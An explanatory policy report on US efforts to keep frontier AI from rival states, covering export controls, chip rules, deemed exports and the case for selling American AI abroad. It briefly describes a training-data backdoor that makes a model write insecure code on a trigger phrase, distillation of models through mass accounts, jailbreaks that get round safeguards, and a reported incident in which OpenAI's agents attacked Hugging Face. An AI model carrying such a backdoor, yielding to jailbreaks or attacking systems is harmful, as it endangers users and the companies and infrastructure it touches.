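# Foreign government access to American frontier AI: the security argument and the proposed controls

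## What a foreign government could take and how American law treats it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them. The security argument for controlling foreign governments' access is that a rival state, most often China in this debate, could obtain these models or gain power over the companies that build them, and then use either against the United States. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about how likely that is and which remedies would do more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about what a state would take, how it would get it, and whether any law would apply.

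The United States has so far relied mostly on export control law, which developed around goods, drawings and software crossing a border. It works well for a shipment of chips but much less well for a customer who pays to type questions into a website.

### What a developer holds

Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, divides an AI system into computing power, data and algorithms. Training combines these to produce the model weights, the learned numbers that a developer stores as computer files. Anyone who has the files can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a hostile government could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. The developer could not recover the files or see how they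 were used. The government would still need enough chips to run the model, and its copy would become more outdated with each new release.

Research methods age more slowly. A state that learned how an American company trains its models, including which experiments failed, could keep training models of its own, though it would have to pay for the computing each time. Employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads, where server security can't protect it. A good part of it was never secret. Massey traces the algorithms behind modern AI to some four decades of open-source software, and points out that a free download involves no transaction, so investment restrictions don't apply. The same problem arises with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

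Training data matters partly because it takes so much work to prepare. Massey cites a 2019 survey that put data preparation at about 80 per cent of the time spent on a new AI application. The survey predates current models, but a state that copied a cleaned and sorted dataset would still avoid that work. A state that could also edit the data could change what the model learns.

Computing power is the asset least tied to a particular model or developer. Chips and data centres can train a state's own model or run a stolen one equally well, and a state can obtain them without involving an AI developer.

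A foreign government could also use the model as a running service. Most customers have API access, which means they send requests over the internet and receive answers while the model's weights stay on the provider's machines. Just Security compares the service, as models improve, to an on-call technical consultant who can revise a design, find the fault in it and explain the fix. The provider keeps some control because it can refuse a request or close an account, but it may not know whom it is serving. The exchange also leaves little evidence that an outside investigator could find independently.

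### Five routes

The first route is theft or tampering. An intruder breaks into a developer's network and copies a model's weights, or an insider adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model later writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. RAND, an American research institute, grades developers' defences against such attackers on a five-step scale.

Distillation is training one model on the answers of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It does not require a break-in or access to the original model's weights. For example, a foreign company might open several thousand accounts, give an American model programming problems, and train its own model on the replies.

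A state can also simply use the model, in which case only the replies have to leave the company. Just Security describes a hypothetical user in a restricted country who tries to get code for a missile guidance system from an American chatbot.

Pressure on people or owners works differently because the person who takes the asset may be authorized to access it. Compelled cooperation is help that a person or company gives a state under legal duty, threat or financial pressure. Suppose an engineer at an American developer has parents abroad, and an official there tells him that their pensions depend on his describing his team's training methods. An investor funded by a foreign state could similarly press a company for technical briefings before the next round of funding.

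The last route is to rent or smuggle chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened controls on sales to China. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in a neighbouring country's data centre. The article adds that some chips were probably diverted into China.

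American law treats these routes differently. Breaking into a server is a crime regardless of the export rules, so the open question about theft is mostly how to prevent it. A customer who asks an ordinary question breaks no export rule unless the government has restricted the customer, the service or the answer. The legal status of renting was less clear for years, and lawyers and data-centre companies could read the rules as permitting it.

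### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An American chip seller might, for example, receive an order from a company in Germany whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

The seller first identifies the item. Under the EAR, an item is a commodity, software or "technology", which broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Each controlled item has a classification number, and advanced AI chips fall under 3A090.

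The next thing to check is the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus and others. The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 Part 740 Country Groups*, and BIS bases its list on those decisions. Macau is outside D:5, but the chip rules usually name it alongside the D:5 countries. Germany raises no difficulty, so the order looks clear on destination alone.

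Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on the end user, the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary of the rules that BIS issued in October 2023, controlled chips need a licence anywhere in the world when they are for a company that is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The German buyer meets that test. The seller cannot avoid the requirement by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts.

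The last step is the licence, BIS's written authority for the export. Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. For the rest, BIS reviews the application. Under the 2023 rules, it presumes denial for shipments to D:5 countries and Macau. It presumes approval for other destinations on its chip-control list, unless the buyer has a D:5 or Macau parent. The seller may still apply for a licence to supply the Beijing-owned buyer in Germany, but is unlikely to get one.

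Model weights were a late and short-lived addition to this system. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control on the weights of advanced models, and that BIS announced before the compliance date in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

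Services fit export controls even less well. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as a significant exception to that advice.

Just Security argues that existing law covers a model's answers, because the legal definitions depend on the content of information and not on who or what wrote it. Testers at the Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on defence exports, and put plain questions to public models from four leading American developers. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of defence equipment.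 The testers used no jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse), so a determined user might get more. They also built nothing from the answers, so it is unclear how many were correct.

One objection is that models learn largely from public material, which both sets of rules exempt. The Just Security article replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published, and that a reply to one user is not publication. That seems right, but someone would have to judge, answer by answer, whether the combination is new. The article also concludes that the developer is probably the legal exporter, because the EAR give that role to the person in the United States with authority to control the sending. Civil liability is strict, so being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the developer. This is a reasoned reading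 of the law, but neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on it when the article appeared.

### When nothing crosses the border

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from the physics laboratory at Stanford, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training among the ways a release can happen.

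A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and any company not organised under US law. An American-registered subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore not a foreign person, which helps to explain why the chip rules depend on where the parent is headquartered.

The deemed-export rule depends mainly on a person's citizenship or permanent residency. BIS generally treats an Iranian who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, and *Deemed exports* confirms that the rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or permanent residents. BIS considers family, financial and professional ties only where a foreign national's status is uncertain. A foreign state could put pressure on an engineer through parents who live there, but the rule does not apply to him if he holds a green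 card.

The deemed export rule can apply to an AI developer's internal use of its own models. A Just Security article notes that these models may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards. If a foreign employee obtained controlled information from one, this could result in a deemed export even if nobody intended it. The article recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, with staff screening and logs of each person's queries.

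### Lists and letters

BIS can also target named parties through the Entity List, which contains foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that may receive specified items only under licence. The government adds a party when it reasonably believes that the party is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In September 2025 BIS added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, citing their part in producing high-performance chips for AI and other uses, with a presumption that licence applications will be denied. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) confirm that American companies may still do some business with a listed party, but treat every such dealing as a warning sign.

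Until September 2025, a subsidiary that was not on the list could buy what its listed parent could not. A rule issued that month extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that BIS suspended the rule within weeks, after trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026.

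An is-informed letter is narrower and faster than a general rule. In it, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for named items. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about sales to China. The firm warns that company-by-company instructions make the requirements volatile. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which restricted foreign access to two of the company's models, illustrated this concern.

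### Who acts in Washington

BIS writes and enforces most of the rules described here, but it rarely decides alone. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on the Entity List. The National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating security policy, can also push a rule forward. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it attributed the rule to the Treasury and the Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies.

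The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses and certain smaller stakes in them. Massey considers its powers alongside the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS relies on, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency.

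Congress grants these powers and can widen them. A proposed Remote Access Security Act would address rented computing. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because the bureau thought it lacked the authority. BIS then issued its November rule without the act.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 made it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (White House, 2026). The order also created a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release.

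An order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It does not change statutes or earlier regulations, and it keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same subject matter. The "Super Intelligence semiconductors" in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) are therefore AI chips. AI companies generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

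### Chronology

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the chip controls and applies them to companies with a parent in an embargoed country.
- 13 January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a control on model weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
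- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on AI security and voluntary review before release.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models; it lifts the order on 30 June.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump orders agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".
- 16 November 2026: BIS releases its rule on remote access to chips and rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

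## The case for keeping frontier AI from rival states

People who want to restrict foreign access to American AI usually write about one leak or one bill at a time. Put together, their statements amount to five premises:

1. Frontier AI gives the state that has it large military, intelligence and cyber advantages.
2. The United States has the most capable models.
3. A rival state, above all China, would use the same systems against the United States.
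4. Stealing, copying or renting American AI costs a rival far less than building its own.
5. Restrictions slow the rival down at a price the United States can bear.

All five premises appear in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, so its evidence needs checking. The paper also makes a value judgment that elected governments, not authoritarian ones, should shape the rules for AI. The premises are empirical claims or forecasts, although judging which sacrifices are acceptable depends partly on one's values.

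### The military value of a better model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to become the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power. He imagines a data centre doing the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, and millions more to weapons research and intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

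The evidence for this forecast so far comes mostly from computer security. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the model first could have exploited those bugs. But the advantage is temporary, because a state that obtains the model later can't exploit bugs that Firefox has already fixed.

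Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offers one reason why a lead of months would matter so much. In a letter to cabinet officials, which his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he compares AI with atomic weapons and argues that the United States must reach some thresholds before an adversary does. His main example is AI that outperforms humans at AI research. Such a system could help build a better successor, which could then help build an even better one, so a country that got there slightly earlier might pull further ahead.

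In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should matter less than the model. Anthropic concedes part of this in its paper, accepting that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by putting AI to use faster across its economy and security services. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's plan is roughly to stay a year or two behind on models and make up for it in applications.

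The first premise would look much weaker if AI-run research hit diminishing returns, or if states with slightly older models and better factories kept matching the leading AI state in military exercises and cyber operations.

### The American lead and Chinese use

Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States leads at the frontier and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power, specifically in making AI chips at the scale needed. Anthropic puts the lead in model quality at several months or more. If a Chinese model beat the best American ones on new tests that neither developer could have trained for, that would refute the premise that the United States leads.

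Comparisons of publicly released models may understate the American lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

The best-documented evidence for the third premise concerns Chinese models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by the Chinese model DeepSeek. Anthropic says the army has also used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Neither example shows the Chinese military using an American model, but Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of training on answers from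 Claude, Anthropic's model. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability this way, others can copy it from that developer.

CNAS also points to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups that entered American infrastructure and telephone networks. The intrusions leave little doubt that China is willing to attack American systems, but the groups succeeded without a model like Mythos, and it is uncertain how much a better model would add. CNAS expects one to make intrusions faster, harder to detect and easier to scale. If Chinese groups obtained models like Mythos and their operations changed little, China's willingness to attack would be a much weaker reason to keep such models from it.

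Even ordinary use of American models might help Chinese intelligence. According to CNAS, the House Select Committee on China found that major resellers of unauthorised access to these models route traffic over state-linked Chinese carriers. Chinese law obliges those carriers to cooperate with the security services, which could then read users' prompts and the models' answers.

### Cheap routes and bearable restrictions

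Banks and Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026 that taking a model's weights is closer to "stealing a finished AI product" than to stealing a blueprint (*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Copying the weights would spare a rival the cost of training, which CNAS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for large runs. CNAS also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that large runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

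The letter's main example is a former Google employee whom a jury convicted of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. The letter does not cite a theft of frontier weights. The Google case shows that a developer's secrets can be stolen, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be for China to take a well-guarded model.

Copying a model by training on its answers is better documented, but its value is hard to measure. CNAS explains that a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. No outside analyst has the data or the money to do that. CNAS instead infers that copying is valuable because capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest in it otherwise. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that copying is worth the investment to the firms, not how much of their progress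 it explains.

On the fifth premise, Anthropic cites Chinese executives who call computing power their main constraint, including one at a large cloud company who described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". It also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Amodei argued that chip controls became more important when DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, though many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

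Supporters of this reasoning can say that the controls work if China falls behind, and that they leak and need tightening if it keeps up. The premise therefore needs a test that it could fail. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips and developers' newer defences against copying may help provide one. If enforcement held and Chinese models still kept pace over the next year or two, it would be hard to go on blaming loopholes.

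The harm restrictions do to the United States also depends on how Beijing responds. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that China could restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. By September 2026 the Trump administration had not sanctioned Chinese firms found to have copied American models systematically. This suggests that officials who accept most of the argument for restrictions still think some would be too damaging.

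### A lead as room for caution

Anthropic also wants a long lead because it leaves time to be careful. When Chinese labs are close behind, it argues, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A developer twelve months ahead could spend four months on testing and still be eight months ahead at release, while one with a two-month lead would fall behind if it took the same time.

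The argument also depends on the leader being more careful than the follower. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It cites a test by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures support the comparison, but the test measures resistance to misuse, and neither finding shows whether a developer would slow down when it could.

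In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes pacing the development of frontier AI. He writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed how badly a more capable system could go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their models safer. He also thinks coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead.

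Four months before Amodei proposed an AI slowdown, Anthropic had described 2026 as a breakaway opportunity for American AI. The two positions are compatible if restrictions slow China down when American developers slow down. Accordingly, Amodei's essay asks Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The hostile Chinese reaction reported in that headline matters because the last step of his plan is coordination with authoritarian governments.

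ChinaTalk examines whether the United States could slow down alone. If American companies trained models at the usual pace but released them six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy and learn from, so the American lead might barely change. Limiting the computing power American companies can use would shrink the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. The result depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

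Even a secure lead over rival states would not force American developers to be cautious, because they also compete with one another. Amodei accepts this, and the second step of his plan is an agreement among companies in democratic countries. He acknowledges that some forms of this agreement are legally difficult without government support.

### Where supporters disagree

One dispute is whether to secure the developers first or restrict their customers. Banks and Grassley start with the developers, asking in their letter how many people have access to each company's weights, how the company vets them, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. CNAS focuses on customers and resellers, because copying gets around companies' defences for their weights. It wants American firms to share signs of copying, such as suspicious accounts and network addresses, and wants the government to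 issue guidance that this would not raise antitrust concerns or breach the federal law on stored communications. It proposes that the government first sanction resellers and ban the supply of AI services to Chinese developers, and impose full blocking sanctions on those developers only if the copying continued.

Anthropic's list starts with chips because, the company argues, a lab short of computing power can't make good use of copied answers either. Most supporters want some of each measure.

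Banks also wants the weights of some American models to be public. According to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*, he asked the administration for incentives to develop such models, to limit dependence on Chinese open-weight models. His position is coherent only if the published models are much less capable than the ones he wants to protect.

Supporters also differ on how far companies should police themselves. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a review before release that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Banks asks what would happen if a company withheld a model or security information for financial or political reasons, but he also opposes "extremely heavy-handed" rules. Amodei wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and he wants the government to be able to block releases. He would limit that power to risks from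 cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with protections against arbitrary or political decisions.

When the government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company called the response "disproportionate", Insurance Journal reports. This objection is consistent with Amodei's proposal, which ties any ban to an independent assessment. Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand later called the administration's standards for judging a model's risk opaque, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

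The June order covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Amodei instead favors a coalition of democracies that share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. CNAS likewise aims its proposed measures at foreign adversaries and those who help them copy American models. A ban on all foreigners is harder to evade through a third country, but it shuts out allied governments and companies.

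Banks and Grassley ask the companies only about Chinese nationals. Yet their letter cites a report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy. Some of those people are American citizens, whom a count of Chinese nationals would miss.

### Models the public has not seen

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Under the Radar* that the June measures missed the most important models. It calls these "undisclosed models", which a company has finished training but only its staff know about and use. AFPI estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of the best public models. The voluntary review covers models that a company plans to release, and the export order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could therefore have kept using a hypothetical,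 more capable "Mythos 5.5".

AFPI worries first that the government would not know such a model existed, and that if China then stole it, China would have better cyber tools than the American agencies defending against Chinese attacks. AFPI also fears misuse by staff. It says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. The second figure is an upper bound, and a researcher's nationality is not evidence that they work for a government.

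The institute offers three options:

- Officials could interpret the voluntary framework as covering undisclosed models, with government access as soon as a model matches or surpasses the best otherwise available inside the company.
- The president could require top companies to give agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury the same access.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including test scores, the computing power devoted to them and known vulnerabilities. This could be compulsory or voluntary.

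Under each option, a classified cyber test would determine which models are covered. A company could not avoid disclosure by saying that a model was unfinished or not planned for release.

Banks took up the proposal in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, in a letter published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). He asked the Treasury how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models. Disclosure would help the government prepare for such a theft but would do little to prevent one. None of the three options would directly stop an employee from misusing a model. Giving several agencies access to a model might even create new places to steal it from, if they received copies rather than testing it on the company's machines.

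Amodei proposes a different kind of outside scrutiny. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished systems. They would see models before they are disclosed, but their job would be to check safety and report incidents. AFPI also wants government agencies to use the models' cyber abilities to strengthen American networks before an adversary catches up.

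## The case for selling American AI abroad on American terms

Supporters of exports worry less about what China could take from American companies than about the rest of the world coming to rely on Chinese AI, even if the best models are still American. Most countries will not build their own frontier models or advanced chips, so they will have to buy them. If the United States refuses to sell, or makes buying slow and uncertain, Chinese companies can offer Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and models that are free to download. A foreign ministry that put its records on such a system would bring them within reach of China's security services, and Beijing could threaten to cut off the service.

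### Dependence as leverage

Suppose a bank in a country that trades with both the United States and China runs its fraud checks on an American model in an American company's data centre. The bank's payments help fund the next generation of chips and models. The provider knows who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, and Washington can make sharing those records a condition of an export licence. If the bank began renting spare capacity to a Russian arms maker, Washington could order the provider to end the service. The bank could switch to a Chinese supplier, but it would first have to adapt its software and retest everything.

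Washington's leverage over a foreign customer depends on the product. A provider can close a cloud or API account within minutes. A chip in the customer's building keeps working, although the seller can withhold software updates, repairs and newer chips. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a customer who has downloaded it. The argument that sales give Washington leverage is therefore much stronger for rented services than for hardware, and it hardly applies to published weights.

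American leverage over foreign customers also weakens with use. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models gave customers abroad a reason to keep a second supplier, and customers with a working alternative are harder to threaten.

The argument also concerns customers in China. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has to spend the money at Huawei or another domestic firm. Nvidia's chips are attractive partly because programmers have spent almost two decades writing tools for CUDA, its software platform. Huawei's software is less mature, but engineers at large customers with no other choice will find its faults and help fix them.

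David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and helped write the July 2025 AI Action Plan, judged the race with China largely by market share. He opposed the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule because it made friendly countries ask permission to buy American chips, and he expected some of them to turn to China instead. He favoured selling China chips just below the best, so that Huawei would not have the whole Chinese market.

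Nvidia made much the same case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that he lobbied Trump in person. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid allegations, which AP could not confirm, of an affair with a suspected Chinese agent. Nvidia also had a financial interest in the argument, as China once provided 13 per cent of its revenue, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). The argument may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to check the company's predictions about Huawei against what has happened since.

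### The American AI exports programme

The AI Action Plan recommends both selling complete American AI systems to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly, so exports and denial are compatible under the plan. On the day the White House published it, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an exports programme. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes the goal as American leadership and less international dependence on foreign adversaries' AI. William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary in charge of trade promotion, went further in the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), saying that continued American leadership depends on exports to allies.

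The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data tools, models, security measures and applications for particular industries. A consortium of companies offers each package. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) explains that American officials present an approved package to foreign buyers as a standing offer. The companies may also get priority for export licences and, according to Pillsbury (2026), referrals for federal financing.

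Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first window closed at the end of June 2026. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times what the Commerce Department had expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff to handle them. On 16 November the department named 33 consortia for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead these consortia, several of them leading more than one, and notes that selection brings government help but not a contract.

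A second route opened on 30 November for consortia formed around a single foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. A full package is harder to leave, because the customer would have to replace every layer at once, so a cautious government might prefer to buy only one layer.

Winter-Levy and Tawil object that the government may promote sales that companies would have made anyway. They argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that officials should treat the programme as economic statecraft. On their reasoning, the number of consortia matters much less than the number of contracts that a Chinese bidder would otherwise have won. Commerce had published no count of such contracts by early December, when the first consortia had held their status for only a few weeks.

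### The H200 decision

China is the hardest case for the dependence argument, because its government wants to replace American suppliers and has companies that can try. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The H200 is much more capable than the H20, which Washington had already cleared for China, but is from an older generation than Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, which remained barred from sale there. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* describes how the administration debated for months how to restrict chips without speeding up the development of Chinese alternatives.

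BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and below a limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. An exporter that wants this treatment has to meet several conditions:

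- It must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that chip factories will not divert capacity from them.
- Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test each shipment there, although it may test a sample.
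- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- The application must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or whose parent companies are.

The last two conditions would give Washington some of the information it is supposed to gain under the dependence argument. However, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in third countries. A company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore get a licence for H200s in Beijing more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia.

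Few H200 chips reached China at first. A Commerce official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that they had received no chips. Each buyer was allowed up to 75,000 chips according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, or up to 100,000 according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Engadget reports that the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government.

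In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still described the quantity of H200 exports to China as very small, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

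On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. It had since stopped shipping them and did not explain why. The sales figure looks too low to cover the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because they would have sold for an average of $4,000 each and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales in that quarter or one of the figures is wrong.

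### Whether China would stay dependent

Advocates of denial reply that China would have moved away from American chips anyway. It was already subsidising its own chip industry before October 2022, while its companies could still buy almost any Nvidia chip. James reports that Chinese-made chips led the Chinese market by August 2026. Supporters of exports can answer that the controls helped domestic chips gain that lead, because Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia and switched to domestic suppliers only when they lost access to its chips.

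Both accounts fit the years before 2026, but the H200 episode favours the advocates of denial. Washington offered China the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the import restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, while Chinese companies needed more computing power. Sacks himself said within days of Trump's announcement that China appeared to be rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Beijing seems to accept that dependence would give Washington leverage, and it is willing to slow its own companies down to avoid that dependence.

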